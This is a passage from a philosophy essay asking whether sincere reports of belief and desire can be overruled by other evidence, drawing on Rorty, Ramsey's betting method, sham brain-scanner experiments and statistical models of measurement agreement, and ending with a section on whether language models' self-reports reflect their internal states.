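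Jones's nervous system may also be unusual. A few people have their heart on the right side of the chest, and doctors accept this without giving up what they know about everyone else. They could likewise keep their theory of pain and accept that Jones feels no pain when a burn causes the usual brain process.

Ana's case is easier to sort out because she can express her belief without the word "believe", by saying "The bridge is safe." Her friends might suspect that she misunderstands "safe", but they can ask her what would make a bridge unsafe and which other bridges she would avoid. If she answers as they would, misuse is no longer a plausible explanation. Either she says the bridge is safe without believing it, or her brain is unusual, or the recorder has made an error. So the defender cannot object that a mistake by Ana would be indistinguishable from a misuse of words, and the neuroscientists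 cannot dismiss her as not knowing what she is saying.

Reports of desire are more like Jones's reports of pain. Suppose the recorder detects none of the brain activity that usually goes with wanting something, and Ana explains that she would happily live abroad if somebody else arranged it all. One friend may say she is wrong about what she wants, and another that she uses "want" for something milder than most people do. Both would expect the same behaviour from Ana, so observing her further is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

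### How many people a recorder can contradict

Rorty added that Jones's case alone would do little to threaten the physiologists' theory, but "a sizable accumulation" of similar cases would threaten it seriously. The same is true of Ana's recorder. If it contradicted 600 of the next 1,000 drivers who tried it, its makers could no longer say that it has an excellent record, since that record consisted largely of agreement with sincere answers.

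So if a measure implied that most self-reports were false, we would no longer have reason to think it measured belief. Davidson came to a similar conclusion from what hearers must assume in order to understand anyone. But any one person's report could still be false, just as any runner in a marathon may finish behind most of the others, though they cannot all do so. Ana may be wrong about what she believes about the bridge even if most people could not be wrong about most of their beliefs. The absurdity of widespread error is therefore no reason to reject the recorder's result in her case.

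The limit also depends on which reports the recorder contradicts. If its readings contradicted nearly everyone about whether they want to be praised, but matched what people said about food, money, friends and bridges, those matches would be some reason to take the surprising result seriously. A recorder that contradicted most people about what they had ordered for lunch and whether they thought it was raining would be much harder to accept.

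### Incorrigibility as a practice that could end

Rorty agreed that nobody can investigate anything while doubting everything at once, but he denied that people must always exempt the same reports from doubt. He imagined a community that lets exorcists settle whether the devil is in the corner of a room. Outsiders might collect such good evidence about devils that they could sometimes catch an exorcist lying, but under the community's rules they could never show that he was mistaken. By Baier's reasoning, talk about devils would then concern a special subject matter that nobody could explain as hallucinations. Rorty concluded that such rules describe how people talk at a certain time, and that later discoveries can change them.

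In "Incorrigibility as the Mark of the Mental" (1970), Rorty developed this into a theory of what makes something mental. Tortoreto explains that Rorty tied incorrigibility to the procedures people accept at a given time, so a kind of report that was incorrigible in one century could be open to correction in the next.

Rorty thought that sincere reports of thoughts and sensations are incorrigible at present, and that this distinguishes thoughts and sensations from physical events. He made a weaker claim about beliefs and desires. Sikora (1974) explains in *Rorty's Mark of the Mental and His Disappearance Theory* that, for Rorty, people also count these, along with moods and intentions, as mental because reports about them are "almost incorrigible". "Almost" allows for cases such as the jealous wife, so even as a description of present practice, Rorty's view does not support the strict reading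 of premise 2.

If this practice is what makes thoughts and sensations mental, then scientists who learned to correct reports of them might put an end to talk of the mental. In his 1965 paper, Rorty explained how a way of talking can disappear by imagining a tribe that blames each illness on a different demon. After eating sacred mushrooms, its witch-doctors see a fat red demon beside every patient with pneumonia. A clever witch-doctor could accept all of modern medicine's claims about germs and add that demons always accompany them. Rorty thought the only good reason to tell him there are no demons is that medicine is simpler without them. Scientists might one day have the same reason to stop talking about sensations. But Rorty predicted that people would almost certainly keep the word "pain" because doing without it would be so inconvenient, just as they keep "table" although they could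 in principle talk about molecules.

It sounds strange that something could be mental for centuries and then stop being mental. Rorty later compared being mental to being a capital crime. After a country abolishes the death penalty, its citizens can say that there used to be capital crimes and no longer are. They can also say that there never were any, because no act ever deserved death. Robert Brandom thinks the most interesting part of Rorty's proposal is the suggestion that materialism could *become* true when people change their vocabulary. He contrasts it with the later view that there are no beliefs or desires, on which materialism would have been true all along. Stich's suggestion about separate stores in the brain fits the later view, because if he is right, nobody has ever believed anything.

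Sikora set out Rorty's argument that the mental could disappear in this way, and Rorty confirmed in a letter that it was his only argument for this. The argument depends on the claim that incorrigibility makes thoughts and sensations mental, which Rorty's own remarks about beliefs and desires make doubtful. People already overrule some reports of beliefs and desires but still call these states mental. It is unclear why pains should stop being mental if people began to overrule reports of them too.

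Tortoreto also thinks Rorty was wrong to conclude that science could eliminate the mental, but he wants to keep a version of incorrigibility. He combines it with Katalin Farkas's view that a state is mental if the person who has it can know about it in a way nobody else can. People can still be wrong about such states, and Tortoreto gives love as an example. On Farkas's view, Ana's beliefs would still be mental even if the recorder corrected her every week. One difficulty, which Tortoreto points out, is that people also have a special way of sensing their own bodies, so Farkas may have to count as mental some states that most people would call physical.

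If Rorty's critics are right, people could stop treating sincere reports as final or nearly final and still talk about beliefs and desires. They would ask Ana what she thinks, check the recorder, and sometimes accept its reading over her answer. Premise 4 implies that they would then be using a new concept. But they already judge what she thinks by her conduct as well as her words, and the recorder would add one more kind of evidence.

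### Sham mind-reading machines

In *Empirical neuroenchantment* (2014), the Montreal psychologists Ali, Lifshitz and Raz used stage magic to find out how people react to a machine that seems to read their minds. They built a ramshackle scanner from 1960s medical scrap and the dome of a salon hair dryer. They asked 58 students to think of a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country, write them down and pocket the paper. The experimenter obtained the answers by a conjuring trick, and a computer displayed them as if the scanner had decoded them. Seventy-six per cent of the students found the machine believable. Even among the 26 who were taking Raz's course on brain imaging, about 65 per cent believed in it, although he had taught them that such mind-reading was impossible and told them that he used to be a magician.

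After seeing their answers on the screen, the students were more willing to believe that the scanner could read even more complex thoughts. Ali and colleagues admit that this may have been a sensible response to a machine that seemed to work, in a university laboratory run by experts. The students accepted that the scanner could find out what they were thinking, but its results never contradicted their own reports, so they never had to choose between the two.

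In a later study, Jay Olson, Raz and others told 60 people that a scanner could read and influence their thoughts. The participants chose arbitrary numbers freely throughout. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, they felt less control over their choices and took longer to choose when they thought the machine was influencing them. The researchers excluded a few people who doubted the machine could do this, so the result applies only to those who believed it could. The result also concerns what people thought had caused their choices, which premise 2 does not cover.

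In the experiment closest to Ana's case, reported in *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2023) convinced 59 people that a sham device could detect their preferences, their mistakes and attitudes they held deep down. The device then displayed a verdict, which the researchers had chosen at random, that the person's brain had a positive or a negative attitude towards charity. About 80 per cent of each group offered reasons why the verdict was true of them, and participants' attitudes shifted towards the verdict they received. The verdict did not affect how they donated.

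So most people accepted the machine's result, at least in what they said. Some may have played along, as some participants in the choice-blindness experiments apparently did, but the shift in attitudes suggests that many took the result seriously. A strict defender of premise 2 can say that the machine changed people's attitudes rather than correcting them, and that they then reported their new attitudes truthfully. She would have to add that the new attitudes had no detectable effect on what people gave. With only 59 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

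These people also seem to have avoided Moorean absurdity. Someone who was told that her brain showed a dislike of charity did not have to say, "Charities do a lot of good, but I don't believe that they do." She could look for reasons to think less of charities until her opinion matched the verdict. If Ana trusted the recorder, she might likewise remember a rumour about the bridge's cables and decide that she had never really thought it was safe. Her friends could not treat her agreement as independent confirmation of the verdict, because the people in Montreal agreed just as readily with a machine whose output contained no information about them.

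## What a test of a belief or desire would have to show

Unlike the sham device in Montreal, Ana's recorder has a good record of matching what drivers say. But its makers would need to show more than that before she should believe it over herself. A test can show that a sincere report of a belief or desire is false if it meets five conditions:

1. The attribution has consequences besides the self-report.
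2. Several measures detect those consequences, and they err independently of one another.
3. The measures agree with self-reports in cases that nobody disputes.
4. Researchers can explain the exceptions, in which the report and the measures disagree.
5. What the measures detect plays the role of a belief or a desire.

A belief would need to have consequences other than what Ana says, or an experimenter would have only her words to measure. If several measures contradicted her, their agreement would be little evidence against her unless their errors were independent. A device would also have to agree with most people about ordinary matters, since otherwise it would probably be detecting something other than belief. If it then disagreed with Ana, the experimenter would have to explain why, because the device could be at fault. The test would also have to show that the device detects belief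 in particular, which even a perfect detector of fear would not do.

### Nothing follows from a belief alone

In *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1926) proposed that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that the degree is the strength of a feeling, because people have hardly any feeling about the things they take most for granted. A person can be prepared to act on a belief without ever doing so, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it, because the circumstances in which the belief would make a difference may never arise.

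Ramsey imagined a traveller at a crossroads who takes the road he thinks is right and then sees someone across the fields. The more confident he is, the less far he will walk to ask the way, so the longest walk he would accept can be used to measure his confidence. Suppose that reaching the right place instead of the wrong one is worth 100 to him, and that the trouble of the longest walk he would accept counts as 20 on the same scale. His degree of belief that he is on the right road is then 1 − 20/100, or 0.8. If reaching the right place is worth only 50 more to him, the same walk shows a degree of belief of 1 − 20/50, or 0.6. Someone who sees how far he walks therefore cannot tell how confident he is without also knowing how much he values reaching the right place.

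Bets have this problem too, although they seem more precise. Suppose Ana has no preference between a ticket that pays £3 if tomorrow is dry and a ticket that pays £2 if it rains. She may think that the probability of rain is 0.6 and value a pound equally, wet or dry. The first ticket is then worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to her, and the second is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Or she may think that the probability of rain is 0.4 and value a pound 2.25 times as much on a wet day, when she cannot cycle to work and needs a taxi. The tickets are then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.4 × 2 × 2.25 = 1.8.

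More bets on the weather would not distinguish the two accounts of Ana. A ticket that pays £*a* if it is dry and £*b* if it rains is worth 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* on the first account and 0.6*a* + 0.9*b* on the second, which is always 1.5 times as much. Both accounts therefore rank all such tickets in the same order, and so do countless others. On one of these, she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and values a pound 1.5 times as much when it rains. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls this the problem of the simultaneous determination of belief and desire.

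### Ramsey's way of separating belief from desire

Ramsey's remedy was to measure what a person wants first, with the help of an event that she doesn't care about.

1. Find a proposition that is "ethically neutral" for Ana, such as that a certain coin will land heads. This means that two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally valuable to her.
2. Check that she believes it to degree ½. Take two prizes, one of which she prefers. If she does not mind whether the better prize goes with heads or with tails, she thinks the two equally likely.
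3. Use the coin to compare differences in value between outcomes.
4. Use those values to work out her degree of belief in anything else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the reasoning behind the check on the coin. If Ana's degree of belief in heads is *h* and the prizes are worth *x* and *y* to her, her indifference means *hx* + (1 − *h*)*y* = *hy* + (1 − *h*)*x*. This simplifies to (2*h* − 1)(*x* − *y*) = 0. Since she prefers one prize, *x* and *y* differ, so *h* must be ½.

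An experimenter could now offer Ana two gambles on the coin. The first gives her a wet day with £4 if it lands heads and a dry day with no money if it lands tails. The second gives her a wet day with no money if it lands heads and a dry day with a sum that the experimenter varies if it lands tails. The sum that leaves her indifferent between the gambles is worth as much to her on a dry day as £4 on a wet one. If that sum is £4, she values money equally in both cases, and her indifference between the original tickets shows that she gives rain a probability of 0.6. If it is £9, a pound is worth 2.25 times as much to her in the rain, and she gives rain a probability of 0.4.

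Ramsey also gave a general rule for the last step. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain outcome worth 40 and a gamble whose outcome is worth 100 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Her degree of belief in rain is then (40 − 0)/(100 − 0), or 0.4.

An experimenter cannot promise Ana a wet day. Ramsey admitted that the experimenter would need "the power of the Almighty" and would have to persuade her that he had it. The experimenter could instead offer her a day in a rainy town or a dry one, but she might not need a taxi there. Ramsey also assumed that, for any given value, there is a possible world with that value in which it rains and another in which it does not. And he assumed that people always do what they think most likely to get them what they want. He wrote that psychologists had universally discarded this theory, but he thought it was still useful as an approximation, like Newton's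 mechanics. Critics have also questioned the assumption that there are ethically neutral propositions, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem that does without them.

An experimenter can check some of these assumptions. If Ana secretly thinks that heads is lucky, the coin will give different results from a die or a shuffled pack of cards. Her preferences also have to be consistent. If she is indifferent between one option and a second, and between the second and a third, she should be indifferent between the first and the third. Ramsey accepted that where such assumptions are false, the corresponding idea of a degree of belief breaks down. His postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), replaced his psychological reading of these degrees with one on which they are a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Ana's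 psychologist needs something closer to the earlier reading, because she wants to know what Ana actually believes.

Ramsey's procedure requires Ana only to choose, not to say what she believes. Her choices could reveal a degree of belief in rain of 0.6 even if she sincerely says that she expects a dry day. So her belief, together with her desires, affects more than what she says about it. But the procedure can change what it measures, as can asking her a question. Ramsey noted that offering a bet may change a person's opinion, just as introducing a charge to measure an electric field can change the field.

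### Whether anyone predicts behaviour from attitudes

Most philosophers assume that attributing beliefs and desires to people helps predict what they will do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you know that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party, so you predict that he will stay away.

*Is folk psychology predictive?*, a challenge on the PhilPapers forum, disputes this. People often predict one another successfully, but the challenger thinks they can always do so without appealing to beliefs and desires. They know from experience that pedestrians look before crossing, expect a good chess player to take an undefended rook, and expect a colleague to arrive at ten because he agreed to. The challenger asks for one real-life anecdote in which someone could not have made a successful prediction without appealing to beliefs and desires.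 A prediction made in another way does not count, even if the person then explains the behaviour by citing a belief and a desire.

Van Cleave and Gauker, in *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks*, have similar doubts. In a well-known experiment, children see a doll put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll then moves the marble to a box. From about the age of four, most children say the first doll will look in the basket. Van Cleave and Gauker point out that these children may simply have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. The children may then work out what the doll thinks from where she will look, rather than predicting where she will look from what she thinks.

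On their account, people attribute beliefs and desires mainly to communicate. A girl whose mother has told her to clear up passes on the command by saying to her brother, "Mom wants us to put away the toys." If her friend Markie tells her that a party starts at four o'clock and she is not sure he is right, she can say, "Markie thinks the party starts at four o'clock," which passes on his answer without vouching for it. Tooming (2016), in *Mental State Attribution for Interactionism*, summarises Gauker's general view as the idea that to attribute a belief is to make an assertion on someone's behalf, and to attribute a desire is to make a command on her behalf.

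The communicative view doesn't let Ana alone decide what others can attribute to her, though it may seem to support premise 2 because she is surely the best person to say what others should assert on her behalf. Tooming thinks that if someone says all races are equal but regularly discriminates, others can treat that person as having asserted that they are not equal. Van Cleave and Gauker also allow attributions that explain behaviour, as when we say that children arrived an hour early for a party because they thought it started at three. Both kinds of attribution depend on something other than what people say about themselves.

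The view also has problems as an account of what attributions are. Some people who have lost most of their grammar through brain damage can still attribute false beliefs. Van Cleave and Gauker reply that these people learned to do so while they still had normal language. Infants of 15 months look longer when someone searches in a place that does not fit her false belief, which suggests that they can attribute beliefs before they can talk. However, Cecilia Heyes suggests that the infants are reacting only to unfamiliar arrangements of colours, shapes and movements, and Tooming finds this promising. Van Cleave and Gauker also hold that young children find it hard to attribute desires that cannot both be satisfied, but deAlwis, in *SSPP 2025*, cites children's success at attributing such desires.

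A test of Ana's belief is possible even if the forum challenge is right about everyday life. The test requires her belief to have consequences, but her friends need not be in the habit of predicting them. Sailors once forecast storms from the look of the sky without knowing about air pressure, but air pressure still affected the weather. *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device* (Morton, 1996) describes a woman who has lost touch with a friend in town because of a strike. She goes to a camera obscura above a gorge because he likes high places and knows that she likes optical curiosities. She does not predict that he will be there, and would not be surprised if he were not. But she would be less likely to find him if she were wrong about what he likes.

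*The Folk Psychological Spiral* (Andrews, 2015) lists ten ways of understanding other people, including stereotypes, social norms, personality traits and their past behaviour. Andrews thinks we need to consider beliefs and desires to predict what someone will do only in fairly strange situations, when the other methods are not enough. An experimenter can arrange such a situation. Ana's friends can predict from her past driving that she will probably take the river road again, but they can't tell from it whether she distrusts the bridge or loves the river. If a visitor who is late for a train asks her for the quickest safe route, only distrust of the bridge would give her a reason to send him the long way round.

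Valins and Ray's experiment on fear of snakes comes close to what the forum challenge asks for. An experimenter who ignored what people believed about the recorded heartbeats would have had no reason to predict that one group would go closer to the snake. The challenger could answer that knowing what each group had been told was enough. But being told something usually has such effects only on people who believe it, so the prediction still seems to depend on an assumption about belief.

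### Estimating accuracy without a standard

If a belief has several consequences, researchers can measure it in several ways. They can sometimes estimate the accuracy of every measure, including self-report, from how often the measures agree. So they don't always need a standard to compare the measures with, contrary to the assumption in premise 3 that they must either use self-reports as the standard or introduce a rival one.

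Suppose researchers measure in three ways whether each of many drivers believes a certain bridge is safe. They ask her, they observe which route she chooses when the routes are otherwise equally attractive, and they time how quickly she sorts pictures of the bridge with words such as "secure". Each measure gives a yes or a no. Report and choice agree in 74 per cent of cases, report and reaction time in 66 per cent, and choice and reaction time in 62 per cent.

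The researchers assume that the measures err independently, so an error in one does not make an error in another more or less likely. They also assume that each measure is equally likely to err in either direction and is more accurate than chance. Two measures agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are *p* and *q*, they agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

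It is convenient to call 2*p* − 1 the measure's lead over chance. It is 0 for a measure that is right half the time and 1 for a measure that is always right. If *R*, *C* and *T* are the leads of report, choice and reaction time, the three agreement rates give three equations:

- *R* × *C* = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- *R* × *T* = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
- *C* × *T* = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives *R*² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *R* is 0.8. Then *C* is 0.6 and *T* is 0.4. The accuracies are therefore 90 per cent for self-report, 80 per cent for choice and 70 per cent for reaction time. The assumption that the measures beat chance is necessary because accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would produce the same agreement rates.

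The researchers can now calculate how often each measure is wrong when report and choice disagree. The report is wrong and the choice right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent of all cases, and the report is right and the choice wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent. So the report is wrong in 8 of every 26 disagreements. The researchers reached this estimate of how often sincere reports are false in such cases without treating any measure as the standard.

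It would not yet allow researchers to correct Ana. A driver's report is wrong while choice and reaction time are both right in 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6 per cent of all cases, and the reverse is true in 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 5.4 per cent. So when both measures contradict a driver's report, she is mistaken only about 51 per cent of the time. If a fourth independent measure, as accurate as choice, also contradicted her, the figure would rise to about 81 per cent. Researchers could therefore be sure that some drivers were wrong about themselves long before they had good grounds to say so of any particular driver.

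Real measures may be better at detecting a belief than at detecting its absence. A more general model therefore gives each measure two unknown probabilities, one of a yes result when the driver has the belief and one of a yes result when she does not. Three measures have six such unknowns, and the proportion of drivers who have the belief is the seventh. Three yes-or-no measures can produce eight patterns of results, and because the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100 per cent, only seven can vary freely. If the measures err independently, these seven frequencies are usually just enough to determine the seven unknowns, though not which of the two groups has the belief. Statisticians call this method latent class analysis.

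With only three measures, the researchers have no information left over to check the model. They would know something was wrong if it gave an impossible answer, such as an accuracy above 100 per cent, but the assumptions could be wrong even if every answer were possible. With a fourth measure, they would have 15 free frequencies and only nine unknowns, so they could test whether the model fits.

### Errors that go together

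The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. If a sincere report is always right, as the strict reading of premise 2 requires, the other measures' rates of agreement with the reports are also their accuracies, 74 per cent for choice and 66 per cent for reaction time. If those two erred independently, they would agree in about 58 per cent of cases (0.74 × 0.66 + 0.26 × 0.34). In the example they agree in 62 per cent, so choice and reaction time have something in common that the reports do not capture.

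A defender of premise 2 can accept this but deny that what they have in common is belief. Some drivers may be afraid of heights, which could make them avoid the bridge and be slow to sort its picture with "secure", whatever they believe about it. The fear would need only a weak effect to explain the results. If choice and reaction time erred independently, they would both be wrong in about 9 per cent of cases. If they are both wrong in 11 per cent, all three agreement rates match those observed exactly, even though no driver's report is false. Counting how often all three measures agree would not distinguish the two explanations either, because the figure is 51 per cent on both.

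Shared errors can also make self-report look more accurate than it is. Drivers who have just called the bridge safe may use it to be consistent, even if they do not trust it. Suppose report and choice are both wrong in 9 per cent of cases, rather than the just under 5 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Self-report could then be only 82 per cent accurate and still produce the same agreement rates.

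| Assumption about errors | Self-report | Choice | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three err independently | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Choice and reaction time tend to err together | 100% | 74% | 66% |
| Report and choice tend to err together | 82% | 74% | 75% |

Since all three rows fit the same data, researchers have to justify the assumption by how they choose their measures. If they suspect fear of heights, they can add a measure that it should not affect, such as how much a driver would pay to insure a parcel that a courier will take across the bridge. They can record her route weeks before they ask for her opinion, so that she doesn't choose the route to match her answer. With four or more measures, they can use the spare frequencies to look for correlated errors.

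Drivers with half-formed opinions are a further problem, because they are likely to give unreliable results on every measure. The model also assumes that each driver either has the belief or lacks it. Someone whom Schwitzgebel would place in between fits neither group, and counting one of her measures as right and another as wrong would be misleading. In such cases, researchers should estimate degrees of belief, as Ramsey did, or conclude that the question has no yes-or-no answer.

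### Undisputed cases and explained exceptions

People could tell hot from cold by touch long before anyone made a thermometer, and nobody would have trusted an instrument that gave a higher reading for snow than for boiling water. Yet we now trust thermometers over touch when the two disagree. On a frosty morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench, but a thermometer shows that they are at the same temperature. We accept this result, rather than concluding that the thermometer is wrong or measures something other than temperature, because different kinds of thermometer give the same reading and we know why touch misleads us. Metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does.

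The temperature case is a counterexample to the reasoning behind premise 3. Makers of a measure may need existing judgments to get started, but they do not have to accept all of them permanently. A defender of premise 2 can object that touch was only a symptom of temperature, whereas a sincere report is the criterion of belief. But she then has to assume that reports have this special status before she can apply premise 3 to belief, so premise 3 cannot help to establish it.

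The undisputed cases show that researchers have not simply chosen a new subject. If a driver says that a shop is about to shut and hurries to reach it, nobody doubts what she believes. A measure of belief should give the right answer for nearly all such drivers, though it need not match their reports perfectly. Ramsey expected different ways of measuring a belief to agree only approximately, and compared this to measuring the time between two events. Before Einstein, people assumed that all the ordinary ways of measuring it would give the same result if used properly. They were wrong, but their notion of a time interval is still accurate enough for most purposes.

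When a report and the other measures disagree, researchers need an explanation that they can test separately. Suppose they suspect that drivers who campaigned for the new bridge cannot admit to themselves that they think it is unsafe. If this lowers the accuracy of the campaigners' reports from 90 to 70 per cent without affecting the other measures, report and choice should agree in only 62 per cent of the campaigners' cases, and report and reaction time in 58 per cent. Choice and reaction time should still agree in 62 per cent. If the campaigners instead distrust the bridge but use it out of loyalty, choice has become less accurate, not report. Report and reaction time should then still agree in 66 per cent of cases, while choice agrees less often with both.

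So the charge of self-deception can add something to the observation that a driver's report and conduct disagree. It predicts which drivers will be exceptions and which pairs of measures will disagree. Ana's psychologist had no such prediction about the eleven drivers whom her sweating device contradicted. Ramsey mentioned in passing that such a device, a "psychogalvanometer", might conceivably measure degrees of belief. To do so, it would have to work much better than the psychologist's did.

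### Whether the measures detect a belief

Even if the model fits perfectly, it shows only that the drivers fall into two groups and that the measures distinguish these groups with certain accuracies. It does not show that one group believes the bridge is safe. The groups might be drivers who often cross it and drivers who rarely do. Familiarity could make someone readier to call the bridge safe, more likely to use it and quicker to sort its picture with "secure". In that case, an error in self-report would be an error about familiarity, and no driver would have been wrong about what she believes.

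Calling the hidden difference "belief" does not make it belief. Stich points out in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* that anyone could turn any theory into a theory of belief and desire by replacing two of its terms with those words. A psychological theory is about beliefs only if it is about beliefs as we ordinarily think of them.

Psychologists have a similar problem with qualities such as anxiety, which have no single test that everyone accepts as the standard. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed it in a 1955 article on what they called construct validity. They argued that researchers support the claim that a test measures such a quality by fitting the test's results into a network of laws that connect the quality to other qualities and to things people can observe. No single result has to serve as the criterion. If a prediction fails, the test may be poor or the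 network may be wrong, and researchers have to find out which.

Many of the causes and effects we expect a belief to have are already familiar. David Lewis held that words such as "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from commonplace remarks about what these states do. He simply assumed that common sense defines them by their causes and effects. *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997), which describes his view, objects that his own theory probably influenced his idea of what people ordinarily think. Even if that objection is right, a state that never responded to evidence and never affected what anyone did would be a strange candidate for a belief.

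The best reply to the objection about familiarity is therefore to intervene. Researchers can show some of the drivers a convincing report of cracks in the bridge. The drivers will be as familiar with the bridge as before, but if the hidden difference is belief, many of them should move from one group to the other. The report should have little effect on the results for other bridges, unless the drivers think those bridges have the same fault. The researchers can also change what the drivers want. A driver who thinks the bridge is unsafe should use it less if she wants to arrive safely, but a stuntman looking for a collapsing bridge might hurry towards it. Neither familiarity nor a fear of heights would produce this combination of results.

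Stich's argument suggests a limit to what a brain recorder could do by itself. He imagines an exact physical copy of himself. Asked whether they have ever tasted a certain wine, both say yes, but the copy is wrong because he has only just come into existence. Stich reasons that their beliefs must differ, since one is true and the other false, even though their brains are exactly alike. A recorder that responded only to the state of the brain would give both men the same reading. It could still be useful, because its operator would only have to take into account whose brain it was, just as someone who hears two people say "I am hungry" has to know who is speaking.

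A strict defender of premise 2 can still refuse to call what the measures detect a belief, as they could with Stich's second store of information. But suppose the detected state changes when the driver reads about the cracks, combines with her desires to determine her route, and leads her to warn her friends. The defender then has to say that the belief the driver reports is her real one, even though it does none of these things. If the driver also keeps defending the bridge in arguments and planning public events on it, the measures would show at most that she is in between believing the bridge is safe and not believing it. Her report would be clearly false only if almost nothing else in her life fitted it.

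The same conditions apply to desires, though desires play a different role from beliefs. If Ana wants to live in Lisbon, news that she cannot go should disappoint her, and a new way of getting there should interest her, other things being equal. Ramsey's method can test what she says about the strength of this desire, because it measures the difference in value between any two outcomes. But the zero on its scale is arbitrary, like zero degrees Celsius, so the method could not show that she has no wish at all to live in Lisbon.

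## Whether an AI system's reports about its own attitudes can be trusted

A chatbot can produce every sentence that Ana produces. It can say that the bridge is safe, that it believes so and, if prompted, that it would love to live in Lisbon. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, mentions that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviews each model it retires and records its stated preferences. Whether such statements deserve as much trust as Ana's depends on how many of the reasons for trusting her also apply to a language model.

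### Where a model's words about itself come from

A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people for other people. They then train it on a much smaller set of example conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust it further towards answers that human judges prefer. The model learns how people describe their own minds from the first body of text, but its developers largely decide how an AI assistant should describe itself.

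Šekrst traced such self-descriptions through two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published intermediate versions. The usual chatbot denial of being conscious was almost absent from the text the models were first trained on but frequent in the example conversations. Training on those conversations made the model talk about itself as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed claims to be conscious. But most of the trained self-description disappeared when Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. Even the finished model described an ordinary human day when she asked for its diary. These models are far smaller than commercial chatbots, and Šekrst warns that a more heavily trained assistant might behave differently.

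This history makes several of the grounds for trusting a person's self-ascriptions weaker for a model. A child learns to say "I want it" in place of reaching, but a model learns the words without ever having reached for anything. Ana's friends can hold her to what she says she wants, but a model usually begins the next conversation with no record of the last. To understand a model, a hearer must assume that it generally uses words like "bridge" correctly, but need not assume this about "I" and "want". The ground that applies best to models requires no introspection. A model asked whether it believes that the bridge is safe can consider the bridge, and its answer will be right if models can judge things and judging is enough for believing. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model also has a mechanism for detecting its own states.

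Ana's friends could compare what she said with how she drove, but experimenters have difficulty making the same comparison with a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that language models have no strong distinction between action and utterance, at least when they only converse. If a model calls the bridge safe in one conversation and tells a driver to avoid it in another, an observer has two pieces of text and no obvious reason to treat either as the conduct that reveals what the model believes. Models that take actions, such as those that write and run software, would give the observer more evidence.

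*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tries to create a similar contrast for preferences. Twenty models from ten providers chose between tasks and had to perform the ones they chose, so each choice had a consequence. All twenty had similar preferences among questions and among occupational tasks. This agreement makes a match between a model's words and its choices harder to interpret, because a model could describe its own preferences correctly just by describing what chatbots generally prefer.

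### An elephant poem and a temperature setting

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) define a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

Comșa and Shanahan's first example fails the test. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its answer listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included a claim to have read the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. Comșa and Shanahan think the model was almost certainly imitating how human writers talk about their work. Some of the steps might loosely correspond to something in the network, but nothing suggests that this is why they appeared in the answer.

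Comșa and Shanahan's second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The user sets it, and the model has no direct access to it. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains for love, and answered "high". The setting affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer, so the report passes their test. The model was sometimes wrong, but they wanted to clarify a concept, not measure accuracy.

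Anyone else who read the sentence about the hordes could have given the same answer. Siyuan Song and colleagues therefore object that introspection requires privileged access as well as a causal link. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, they found that models estimate their own temperature no better than that of other models. Comșa and Shanahan can reply that on some theories, such as Carruthers's, people also learn about themselves by interpreting evidence. But if a model does nothing more than interpret evidence, its reports about itself have no more authority than a careful reader's reports about it.

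*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) separates two questions that the causal test combines. A self-report is faithful if it matches the speaker's behaviour, and grounded if the state or process reported helps cause the report. The answers about temperature were both faithful and grounded, but a report can be faithful without being grounded. For example, a model may correctly say that it is a transformer-based language model only because its developers trained it to say so. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) credits Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett with the general worry that an accurate report may not depend on the state it describes.

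Šekrst adds the requirement that the word "I" refer to the speaker, which people meet without noticing. A model that has completed only its first stage of training continues whatever text it receives, so when it writes "I am tired", "I" refers to whoever might have written that text.

### Planting a concept

The most direct way to find out whether a report is grounded is to change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models at Anthropic. He set four conditions for introspection:

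1. The model's description of its internal state is accurate.
2. The description depends causally on that state, so it would have been different if the state had been different.
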